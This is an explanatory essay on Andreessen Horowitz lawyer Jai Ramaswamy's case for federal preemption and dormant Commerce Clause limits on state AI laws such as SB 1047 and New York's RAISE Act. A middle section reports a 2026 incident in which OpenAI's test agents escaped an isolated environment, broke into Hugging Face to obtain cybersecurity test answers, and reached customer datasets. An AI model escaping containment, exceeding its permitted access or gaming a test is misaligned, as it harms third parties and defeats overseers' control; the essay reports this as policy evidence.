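# Jai Ramaswamy on federal preemption and constitutional limits on state AI laws

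## Who Jai Ramaswamy is and what the dispute over state AI laws is about

Jai Ramaswamy is the chief legal and policy officer of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. He argues that Congress should write any rules for building artificial intelligence (AI) models, and that states should punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud and discrimination, within their borders. He also argues that the US Constitution already limits how states may regulate AI, even if Congress does not act, and that many state AI bills risk exceeding those limits.

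The dispute arose because the states acted on AI before Congress did. In 2024 the states enacted more than 100 AI laws while Congress passed none, according to *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). Some state proposals would require companies to test, document or audit a model before releasing it. An AI company usually offers one model to the whole country, so such a rule in New York or California can end up binding engineers in Texas. Some defenders of the state laws reply that the states have a duty to act while Congress does nothing.

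### From bank prosecutions to venture capital

Ramaswamy spent more than a decade at the Justice Department. According to a16z's biography of him, he prosecuted white-collar crime in the Southern District of New York, worked in the department's computer crime section, and later led its Asset Forfeiture and Money Laundering Section, where he oversaw the cases against the banks BNP Paribas and HSBC. He pursued cybercriminal syndicates while in the computer crime section, according to an older Federalist Society profile.

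After prosecuting banks, he managed anti-money-laundering compliance risk worldwide at Bank of America and was head of enterprise risk management at Capital One. He then became head of risk and compliance at cLabs, a company that works on the cryptocurrency platform Celo.

In 2021 Ramaswamy joined a16z's crypto team as chief regulatory officer. The colleague who announced the hire singled out Ramaswamy's 2020 article on "unhosted" wallets, which are crypto wallets that people control themselves, without a bank or exchange. The Treasury was considering restrictions on them, and he argued that restrictions would hinder the fight against illicit finance. He later made a somewhat similar argument about AI, that the law should target crimes rather than the tools used to commit them.

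Ramaswamy's background is unusual for someone who wants light rules on software builders. The Bank Secrecy Act, which he enforced, works largely by making banks keep compliance programs and file reports, and he later ran such programs. He and his colleagues write that paperwork-heavy rules favor companies with big legal departments, which he has seen from the inside.

He also has a doctorate in social and political science from Cambridge. In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, a podcast with his colleague Matt Perault and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, he called himself a former "historian of political thought" who now pursues the subject as a hobby. His argument on the podcast reflects that background, as he discusses the 1780s well before any court case.

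His employer, a16z, has money at stake. In a letter opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, a16z (2024) disclosed that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, the sort of company these laws would regulate. It has kept investing since then, with a $1.1 billion AI infrastructure fund that Deutscher reported in *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (2026).

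The firm says it speaks for "Little Tech", its name for startups, entrepreneurs and small developers rather than the largest technology companies. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), a filing to the federal government, a16z asks that federal policy put these companies first. "Little" is relative, since several startups in a16z's portfolio had each raised well over $100 million to pay for training models, according to the letter on SB 1047.

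### Who signed what

a16z's AI policy essays have different authors, though people often treat them as one body of work. Matt Perault is the firm's head of AI policy. He previously directed a technology policy center at the University of North Carolina and was head of global policy development at Facebook, according to the notes to CSIS's podcast episode *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026).

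Perault was the sole author of two essays in early 2025. Perault's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), published in January, is the source of the comparison between AI models and hammers. The law punishes a person who hits someone with a hammer but does not dictate how to make the hammer. Perault's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025), published a week later, would have Congress regulate the design, construction and performance of models and leave the states to enforce their consumer protection, civil rights, criminal and antitrust laws.

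In March 2025, a16z sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. Ramaswamy wrote the summary, *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (2025), with McCune and Perault. It calls for the federal government to lead on models and for lawmakers to regulate harms. He has made the same case with Perault and the a16z investor Martin Casado on a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*.

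The constitutional argument is more clearly his. He and Perault both signed the Commerce Clause essay of September 2025 and its April 2026 sequel, *The Evidence Gap*, which is about the data judges would need to weigh a state AI law's costs against its benefits.

An early version of the argument appears in the SB 1047 letter of August 2024, which predates all of these essays. Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) names Ramaswamy as the sender. The letter, written on the firm's behalf to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, is much blunter than the later essays. It states that SB 1047 "violates the U.S. Constitution". A year later, Perault and Ramaswamy wrote only that many state bills "risk crossing that line". The cautious wording better reflects what they can show, since they also concede that the doctrine's precise boundaries are hard to make out.

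### Who has the power to legislate

Under the Constitution, Congress has only enumerated powers, which means it can legislate only on the subjects the document lists and on what follows directly from them. One of those subjects is commerce among the states, listed in the Commerce Clause. States don't need a listed power to legislate because they hold police powers, a general authority to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of the people within their borders. This is why states license doctors, run schools and define most crimes.

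Ramaswamy traces the split to problems under the Articles of Confederation, the charter that preceded the Constitution, when states obstructed one another's trade. He told Frazier that some states could have gone to war and that smaller ones might have become commercially tied to Britain. The framers responded by giving Congress power over interstate commerce. Ramaswamy applies this history to AI by arguing that "the who determines the appropriate how." In his view, states have historically dealt with misuses of technology, and the federal government should set national standards for the technology itself.

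He also suggested sorting the bills by whether they reflect real concern for the state's own residents or an attempt to act in Congress's place because Congress has not acted. Some sponsors have said openly that they are doing the latter, according to Frazier. But bills are hard to sort by motive, because a legislator can want to protect constituents and prod Congress with the same bill.

The history explains why Congress got the power over commerce, but not whether the states lose that power even when Congress leaves it unused. Frazier, who is broadly on Ramaswamy's side, called that "a very tricky question".

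Matters are clearer once Congress does pass something. Federal law is supreme, so a state law that collides with a valid federal one gives way. This displacement is preemption. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, a panel that Perault moderated, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem went through the ways it can happen:

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes into a statute that states may not pass certain kinds of law.
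- **Conflict preemption:** nobody could obey both laws at once, or the state law would undermine what the federal law is for. Suppose a federal statute ordered developers to keep certain test results secret and a state ordered them to publish the same results. The state's order would fall.
- **Field preemption:** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, even for laws that contradict nothing federal.

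A federal law can also set only a minimum, which is called floor preemption. Under the federal minimum wage, for example, employers must pay at least the federal rate, but a state may require more. Floor preemption would not give Ramaswamy what he wants, because it would leave in place the stricter state AI laws he objects to.

Kedem also said that a federal law need not match the state laws it displaces. Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, is not a tort law, yet it blocks many state tort claims. So Congress could override state transparency rules for AI without writing its own. That would be lawful, but not necessarily popular. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a moratorium on state AI laws that, according to the legal research group LawAI, would have replaced them with nothing.

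Congress faces limits. Another member of the panel, William Jay, said its commerce power over technology is still very broad, but he thought a sweeping federal law might face constitutional problems if it covered something like medical malpractice standards, which states usually set. Congress also cannot commandeer the states, which means it may forbid them to pass a type of law but may not order them to pass one or make their officials enforce federal rules.

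Custom has restrained Congress from preempting state laws more than legal limits have. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reviewed how the federal government handled earlier technologies and found that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area. Differences between state laws have not usually been enough to justify preemption; the industry also had to form a truly national market, where economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. Ramaswamy and his co-authors say that AI development is "inherently a national" market. If they are right, AI meets Carnegie's condition for some preemption, but differences between state laws would not by themselves prove that the market is national.

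All of this requires a federal statute. Where Congress has passed none, anyone asking a court to strike down a state AI law needs another ground. Ramaswamy and Perault rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts infer from the Commerce Clause even when Congress has not legislated.

### Developers, deployers and open models

Their position also depends on a distinction between developers and deployers. A developer builds a model and trains it by running enormous amounts of data through it to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. A deployer offers the model to users in a product or service. A hospital that puts a chatbot on its appointments page is a deployer, and so is a bank that screens loan applications with a model it licenses. Frazier is happy for states to decide how doctors and schools use AI, but he and Ramaswamy object when states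 regulate developers.

Ramaswamy's reason is that training takes months and costs too much for a company to train a separate model for each of 50 state standards. He doubts that even the largest companies could do it, and he is sure that a startup could not. A state that regulates training therefore sets the standard for everyone. This argument is persuasive against a law that dictates how to train a model. It is weaker against a law that requires a written safety protocol or a description of test procedures, as New York's RAISE Act does in part. A company can write one document for several states without retraining anything, so the remaining objection is to the legal costs.

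Open-source models make the line harder to draw. Their developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, alter and run the model. For example, a small team in Seattle might release a model, a company in Austin might adapt it for medical questions, and a clinic in Albany might offer the result to patients. The Seattle team would have no contract with the clinic and might not know it exists. The Austin company would have changed the model, so it would arguably be a developer too. Perault said on the a16z podcast that more and more models are made through this kind of remixing. That supports his claim that state rules on developers have effects beyond the state's borders. It also makes "regulate the use, not the development" harder to apply than it sounds, since the same company may do both.

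### How much the states have legislated

The essays that Ramaswamy signed give large numbers: more than 100 state AI laws in 2024, more than 1,000 bills in 2025, and over 1,500 bills in 45 states by March 2026. These are a16z's figures, but independent trackers mostly bear them out. One is MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from a firm that follows state legislatures and whose running tracker| 

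shows fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023. Another is Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted more strictly in FPF's *The State of State AI* (2025), keeping only the bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perault and Ramaswamy | over 100 laws | over 1,000 bills | |
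| Ramaswamy and Perault | | over 1,000 bills | over 1,500 bills by March |
| MultiState | 634 bills, 99 laws | 1,208 bills, 144 laws | |
| Tech Policy Press | | 159 laws | 109 laws by July 1 |
| FPF | | 210 bills, 20 passed | |

It is hard to tell from the totals how many bills Ramaswamy would object to. FPF's stricter method cuts the 2025 figure by about four fifths. When Ramaswamy asked Frazier how many of that year's roughly 1,100 bills were genuine exercises of state power, Frazier said the vast majority were narrow and dealt with local concerns. The number of bills introduced is also a poor guide to how many become law. Legislators had introduced more bills by March 2026 than in all of 2025, yet by July 1 the states had enacted slightly fewer AI laws than by the same date a year earlier (109 against 121).

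*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports that the content of the bills has also shifted. Broad frameworks covering every sector lost ground in the 2026 sessions, and lawmakers turned to narrower rules for particular products and uses. That is closer to what a16z has been asking of the states. Engine still objects, because a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen different sets of obligations, even if each set is narrow.

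## Why he would regulate uses of AI and not the building of models

SB 1047, the California bill that Ramaswamy wrote to oppose in 2024, was very different from narrow rules for particular products. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it that February to require the companies that build the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. It applied to a model if training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost at least $100 million. Wiener noted in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter to the two investment firms, that no publicly released model had yet used that much computing.

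The developer of such a model would have had to write a safety protocol, test the model before release, hire an outside auditor and keep the ability to shut the model down. Its officers would have had to certify the model's risks to the state under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation, or about $10 million for a model at the threshold, and 30% for later violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and later signed a narrower one, SB 53, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

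### The exchange with Wiener

Ramaswamy's 14-page letter for a16z, dated August 2, 2024, answers Wiener's July 1 letter point by point. Much of their disagreement was about what the bill meant, and both overstated their readings of it.

The bill had no exemption for startups, only thresholds that few of them would meet. Wiener insisted that startups fell outside it, and Ramaswamy replied that their training costs routinely passed $100 million. His evidence was that several startups had raised more than that from investors, but this doesn't show that training any one model cost that much, because the money was raised to train all of a company's models.

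Ramaswamy's argument was stronger for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to adapt it. The bill also applied to anyone who fine-tuned one of these large models with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. That much computing would still be expensive, at roughly $30 million if 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, as the bill's main thresholds imply. But he expected the number to look small before long. At least three existing models had passed it, up from none 16 months earlier, and he recalled export controls from the 1990s on "supercomputers" slower than a modern smartphone. The comparison works for fine-tuning but much less well for models trained from scratch, because their $100 million minimum would have risen with inflation and cheaper chips would not have lowered it.

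Ramaswamy also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. He relied on the bill's definition of "derivatives", which included lightly altered copies. But that definition determines only which models count as derivatives, not who has duties for them.

Wiener was right that a developer would have to lie knowingly to commit perjury, and Ramaswamy largely conceded this. He still worried that officers would have to swear to guesses about how likely and how large a disaster might be. Their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable risk, and the state would learn little from the list.

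Ramaswamy objected more broadly that SB 1047 addressed harms that are already crimes. Federal law punishes people who make bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks, while the bill applied to companies whose models might help them. The big labs had already promised the White House to test their models, but Wiener wanted a law because companies can drop promises when their leaders change or competition grows.

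Wiener also argued from existing law, writing that people harmed by a model can already sue its developer for damages, whereas SB 1047 would let only the attorney general sue, and only if the developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Ramaswamy answered that contracts between software companies and their users limit claims for damages. The court decision he quoted concerns purely economic losses, and it would be a poor defense against an injured person who never signed a contract. His better argument was that the attorney general could seek an order to shut down or delete a model, which would also take it away from every business that relied on it.

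His strongest objection concerned open-source models. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Wiener wrote that this applied only to models still in the developer's possession, and that he had amended the bill to say so clearly. Ramaswamy read the definition's words about control as limiting only derivatives, not the original model. A developer that has published its weights cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers. If he was right, nobody could have released a covered model openly and obeyed the law, whatever Wiener intended.

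Two of Ramaswamy's objections in the letter are hard to reconcile. He objected that the bill reached developers with no connection to California, and also that developers could escape it by leaving the state. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

### The general argument

By January 2026 Ramaswamy had a fuller version of this argument, which he set out with Perault and Casado on a16z's podcast. It starts from existing law. A lender that discriminates breaks the same law whether or not it uses a model, and nobody is exempt, he said, "just because you happen to be using AI".

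Drawing on his years prosecuting computer crime, Ramaswamy compared building AI models to writing malware. He said that writing malware is not itself a crime, but sending it out to compromise other people's computers is. Security testers write much the same code to find weaknesses, so a ban on writing it would affect them too. He thinks the same reasoning applies to models because nobody can separate good uses from bad by looking at the mathematics.

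As a counterexample, Perault pointed out to his colleagues that governments regulate how companies build cars and airplanes. Casado answered by citing the history of software policy and agreed that a computer inside an airplane should meet aviation rules. He did not explain why a very capable model is more like ordinary software than like an airplane.

Casado argued that a rule on development has to describe the system being developed, and that any description will leave loopholes because there is no settled definition of AI. Ramaswamy said that if legislators wrote a law around today's language models, "in about a generation of models, it's going to be irrelevant". He prefers "laws of general applicability that are technology neutral". These are good arguments against a law that depends on the word "AI". But SB 1047 depended more on how much computing and money went into a model, and Wiener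 argued that with those thresholds no court would mistake ordinary software for a covered model. Thresholds also become outdated, but a legislature can update a number more easily than a definition.

Another reason is the cost of compliance, which is harder for startups to bear. Ramaswamy said of a large company facing many rules that "your innovation will slow down, but it's not going to stop", whereas two founders may have no one to spare for compliance. Casado added that an investor had recently withdrawn an offer to a startup because of uncertainty about regulation, but this is a single anecdote, and Casado himself invests in such startups. The cost argument is also weaker against a law that exempts smaller developers, which is partly why Ramaswamy spent so much of his 2024 letter on the thresholds.

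The last step is marginal risk, meaning the risk a new technology adds to that of existing tools. Casado wants lawmakers to establish that added risk before they write new rules, as he says they did with the internet. Ramaswamy borrowed the term but asked a slightly different question: "what is not covered today that you want to be covered". The two questions can have different answers. AI might make an old crime much more common even though the law already covers it, or it might expose a gap in the law that was always there.

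Ramaswamy argues for waiting because people are bad at foreseeing harms. He called it "a fairy tale" to think that anyone at the start of the internet could have predicted how people would use and misuse social media. He also said that "this isn't a call for no regulation". Casado said he would discuss rules on development if somebody built a system they could not contain and showed that it posed a risk today's computers do not. In his view, nobody had shown such a risk.

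### One fraud under two rules

Suppose a man uses an AI model to clone a teenager's voice, phones her grandmother pretending to be the girl, says he is in jail, and collects $8,000 for bail. Under a rule on uses of AI, a prosecutor would charge him with fraud and have to prove that he lied to get the money. The model would matter only as evidence, and he would face the same charge if he had imitated her voice himself.

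Now suppose the state has a development rule that requires companies building voice models to test how easily their models imitate private individuals and to keep the results. A company that skips the test breaks the law even if nobody loses money, and the grandmother has still lost $8,000 even if the company complies. Perault makes the point that rules on development do not change whether a criminal is liable for fraud. He suggests that prosecutors may instead need technical training for such cases.

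The development rule looks better if the caller lives abroad and makes ten thousand untraceable calls. The prosecutor then has no defendant, but the company can still be found, and its test might have led it to block or mark cloned voices. However, if the company had published the model's weights, the caller could probably have removed the block. SB 1047 would not have applied to the grandmother's case, since it dealt with catastrophes.

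### Where punishment comes too late

Ramaswamy's approach suits fraud because each loss is limited and usually has a culprit. It is weaker when the possible harm is larger than anyone could pay for. A company worth $5 billion that might cause $50 billion in damage can lose only $5 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it reason to guard against about a tenth of the harm. Ramaswamy said on the podcast that society has to "deal with those risks as they actualize themselves". Society could at least do that with social media, because the harm built up over years, but it may not get a second attempt after a catastrophe.

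He could reasonably answer that rules written in ignorance may require the wrong precautions, and that their costs are certain while the catastrophe is not. But developers can gather evidence of risk before anyone is harmed, by testing what a model can do before release. The results would be the evidence of marginal risk that he and Casado ask for. Developers often have reasons to keep those results private, so a policy of waiting for evidence needs some way to make them share it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, called for better information-sharing requirements after an incident that nobody had to report.

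### The break-in at Hugging Face

That incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, including an unreleased one, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. AI agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the tests.

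About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents reached five customer datasets.

This is close to the case Casado had described six months earlier, of a system its builders could not contain. It also doesn't fit the malware comparison well, because that comparison assumes a person decides to send the malware, and nobody is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. In 2024 Ramaswamy cited the federal computer crime statute as proof that the law already prohibits large cyberattacks, but that statute mostly punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, so it seems hard to use against OpenAI.

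A defender of his view could say that OpenAI was using its own model and should answer for the result like any other user. That may be his best reply, but it leaves little difference between use and development. If running a model in a test counts as use, then a rule about how to contain models during tests regulates use, and his view would allow much of what the safety bills require.

The break-in also embarrassed supporters of development rules. SB 53 "centers on the development stage", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, another law firm. But Pho reported that the law did not cover the hack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen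 SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's requirements to write a protocol and take precautions might well have applied. But in 2024 he had assured a16z that the state could sue only after a catastrophe. Access to five datasets is not a catastrophe, so by his account the attorney general would probably have had no case under the bill.

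### California's suit against OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on other grounds on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general statutes on its first page, neither of them written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law covers harms to rights that a whole community shares.

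Ramaswamy could fairly claim this as support, since a state used general law against harm done with AI, even though the harm came before any customer had the unreleased model. Other plaintiffs are trying the same approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT under laws including consumer protection, negligence and nuisance, National Law Review (2026) reported. Four days before Bonta's suit, advocacy groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

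The state may not win its suit, however, and the penalties may be small even if it does. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count many more violations, and Xinhua reports that the state also wants any profits from the alleged violations. Still, a single violation of SB 1047 could have cost about $10 million.

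The suit also supports the critics' point about information. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had worked constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

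Part of the state's case is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue on that ground, so the suit may lead other developers to promise less. SB 53 counters that by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. A California State Assembly committee noted that developers must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but that the bill sets no specific standards for the plans. SB 1047 went further by requiring a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

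Bonta most wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, and that request may trouble Ramaswamy more than the penalties would. The complaint is largely about how the company tests and monitors models during development. If Bonta wins, a San Francisco judge could set conditions for that work after the damage has occurred, under statutes that don't mention AI. OpenAI offers its models nationwide, so the order would affect people outside California, and Ramaswamy's rule against AI-specific development laws would not have prevented it.

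## The argument that the Constitution already limits state AI laws

State legislatures can reject Ramaswamy's policy case for regulating uses of AI, but he also argues that the Constitution denies them the power to pass some AI laws. In their September 2025 essay, Perault and Ramaswamy take three principles from court decisions on the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states to help its own, burden interstate commerce excessively compared with what its own residents gain, or control conduct that takes place entirely outside its borders, which is the principle of extraterritoriality.

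They set discrimination aside because few AI bills treat out-of-state developers worse than local ones. This is a significant concession, because the rule against discrimination is much more secure than the other two branches of the doctrine. The appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina said in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained* that it is the branch "basically all the justices agree on".

### Cantaloupes and pork

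The rule on excessive burdens comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in the state, and one company would have had to spend $200,000 on a packing plant it did not need. The Supreme Court ruled for the company. Under the Court's test, a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its supposed local benefits.

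The U.S. Supreme Court split over this test in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. Pork producers sued. They estimated that the rule would raise farm production costs by 9.2%, with most of the increase falling at first on other states because California imports almost all its pork. The lower courts dismissed the suit before anyone had presented evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by five votes to four, but the five justices in the majority had different reasons.

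| Question in *Ross* | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is a law almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls commerce in other states? | None | All nine |
| Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Barrett, Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Can a court weigh costs like these against benefits like these? | Sotomayor, Kagan, Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
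| Was it right to dismiss the suit? | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson |

Only four justices in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* found the burden insufficient, and five disagreed, so Perault and Ramaswamy are wrong to write that a majority did. Their essay also describes the four dissenters as ready to invalidate California's law. In the opinions that Barnett and Blackman (2023) excerpt, Chief Justice Roberts would only have sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the producers had a claim under *Pike*.

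The essay's mistake about the majority weakens its own argument. If five justices accept that costs spread through a national market can be a substantial burden, a startup suing over an AI law has a stronger case than the essay suggests. Justice Barrett agreed with the dissenters about the burden, but she voted against the producers because she thought no court could weigh it against Californians' moral objection to cruelty.

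The correct count may not help much in a trial court, because when a majority agrees on the result but not on the reasons, lower courts have to work out which reasoning binds them. Mezzina said there is an argument that the four-justice view of the burden is binding, even though five justices rejected it. Legal Planet's *Has the Supreme Court Declared Open Season on Interstate Commerce* (2023) called the status of the *Pike* rule unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* describes the ruling in its title as narrowing the doctrine, and Perault and Ramaswamy accept that it did.

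### Conduct in another state

The justices unanimously rejected the producers' extraterritoriality argument. Justice Gorsuch wrote that nearly every state law has some effect outside the state, and that the older decisions the producers relied on had struck down laws protecting local sellers from outside competition.

The principle survives in part. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied it to a Minnesota law against steep drug price increases in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025). The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* describes this as one of the first major appellate rulings on the subject since *Ross*. Perault and Ramaswamy say the law concerned insulin, but it covered all generic and off-patent drugs, and the court's opinion does not mention insulin. Minnesota conceded that the law would let it penalize a Colorado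 manufacturer for the price charged to a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later ended up in Minnesota. The court held that the law was probably unconstitutional and upheld a preliminary injunction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota made the outcome final that November in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), after the two sides filed a stipulation.

A developer in Seattle whose model ends up in New York is somewhat like the Colorado manufacturer. But the Eighth Circuit relied on a line of cases about one state controlling prices in another, and AI safety laws do not set prices. Courts disagree even about laws on drug prices. A federal court in Illinois refused in 2025 to block that state's price-gouging law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices*.

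California's pork law regulated sales within California. Mezzina contrasted it with a hypothetical law that made it illegal to raise pigs inhumanely anywhere if the pork later reached California. That law would have regulated farms in Iowa, which he thinks still raises serious constitutional questions. A law against offering New Yorkers an untested model resembles the real pork law, while a law that orders a Seattle company to test its models because somebody might use them in New York is closer to the hypothetical one.

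In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Frazier bases the principle on the Import-Export, Privileges and Immunities, and Full Faith and Credit Clauses as well as the Commerce Clause. Gorsuch left room for this by noting that the Constitution limits a state's territorial reach in other ways too, and William Jay, on a16z's panel, added the Due Process Clause. Having several possible sources makes it more likely that some limit exists, but does not settle where the limit is. Frazier concedes that there is little consensus on where the rule comes from, and that the line is hard to draw when nearly every law affects people elsewhere.

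Thomas Farlow, a Vanderbilt law student, goes further in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, arguing that state AI laws taken together could halt development, which would almost certainly be an excessive burden. But a court usually reviews one state's law at a time, and would have to decide how much of the combined burden that law causes.

The industry's own lawyers were more careful. In December 2025 the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* for the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and investors. a16z and Y Combinator backed the network's launch, according to Axios' *Little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025). The memo names the network as the client but does not disclose who paid for it, so the evidence shows only that a group a16z backs commissioned it.

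The memo is restrained, given its client. It advises that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders, and that courts rarely accepted *Pike* claims even before *Ross*. According to the memo, a challenge is more likely to succeed where a company cannot leave the state's market, make a separate product for it or pass the cost on to customers. The memo also repeats the essay's mistake about the majority, which makes *Pike* claims look a little harder to win than they are.

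### The RAISE Act and a developer in Washington State

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that state AI bills impose costs on other states that may far exceed the benefits at home, and leave Little Tech with few ways to avoid those costs. They judge a law by five factors: whether its costs are excessive, whether it reaches conduct in other states, whether it causes non-financial harm, whether it disrupts the flow of commerce, and what options companies have for limiting the cost.

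Their main example is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature had passed but the governor had not yet signed. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that the American Innovators Network had already prepared a memo opposing the act.

Suppose a company in Washington State trains a large open-source model, publishes the weights and has no customers in New York. A New York firm downloads the model and builds a service on it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it would arguably have covered the Washington company's model.

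The company's costs would have included writing and publishing a safety protocol and keeping test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Perault and Ramaswamy see little benefit in return, writing that the bill lacks "a single provision" that strengthens protection against unsafe or harmful use. But the bill required safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and it prohibited the release of a model that created such a risk. They quote the safeguards requirement themselves and complain that the prohibition could keep a model off the market.

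The company has a real grievance about the bill's reach, because it would do all the work in Washington State and never chose to enter New York's market. The claim of harm beyond money is weaker. Perault and Ramaswamy suggest that assessing catastrophic risks could distract small developers from everyday safety problems. They take this factor from Roberts's dissent in *Ross*, but he denied that the harms he had in mind were "noneconomic". The bill also doesn't look much like the laws that courts have struck down for disrupting traffic. Iowa, for example, banned the 65-foot trailers that were standard in the rest of the Midwest, so truckers had to drive around the state or reload. New York would not have stopped a model at its border unless the attorney general obtained an order against releasing it.

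The essay is most convincing on compliance options. Pork farmers could meet California's standard for all their pigs, keep a separate line for California, or stop selling there. A developer that has published its weights cannot withdraw from New York, and a license that forbids use there is easy to ignore. If the model is free, there is no price to raise. But an online service can treat visitors differently depending on their location. When CNN challenged a California rule on video captions, the state answered that CNN could add them for Californians only.

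Even the open-source developer could follow New York's rules for every copy, which may be cheaper than rebuilding barns would be for the pork producers in *Ross*. Perault and Ramaswamy also admit that a judge might treat giving a product away as a company's preferred way of doing business, which the four-justice opinion in *Ross* said the Constitution does not protect.

But the company in this example could not be a typical startup. The bill applied only to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, also counted as frontier models, but the bill covered their developers only if they had spent more than $100 million in total. The essay's claim that every open-source developer would have to comply is therefore untrue of RAISE.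 In the essay's scenario, a plaintiff in New York also blocks a release, but only the attorney general could have sued.

### The law New York ended up with

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She wrote that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Pressure from the technology industry also contributed to the changes, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced almost all of the original text. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

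| | Bill the essay attacked | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Anyone who trains a frontier model, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
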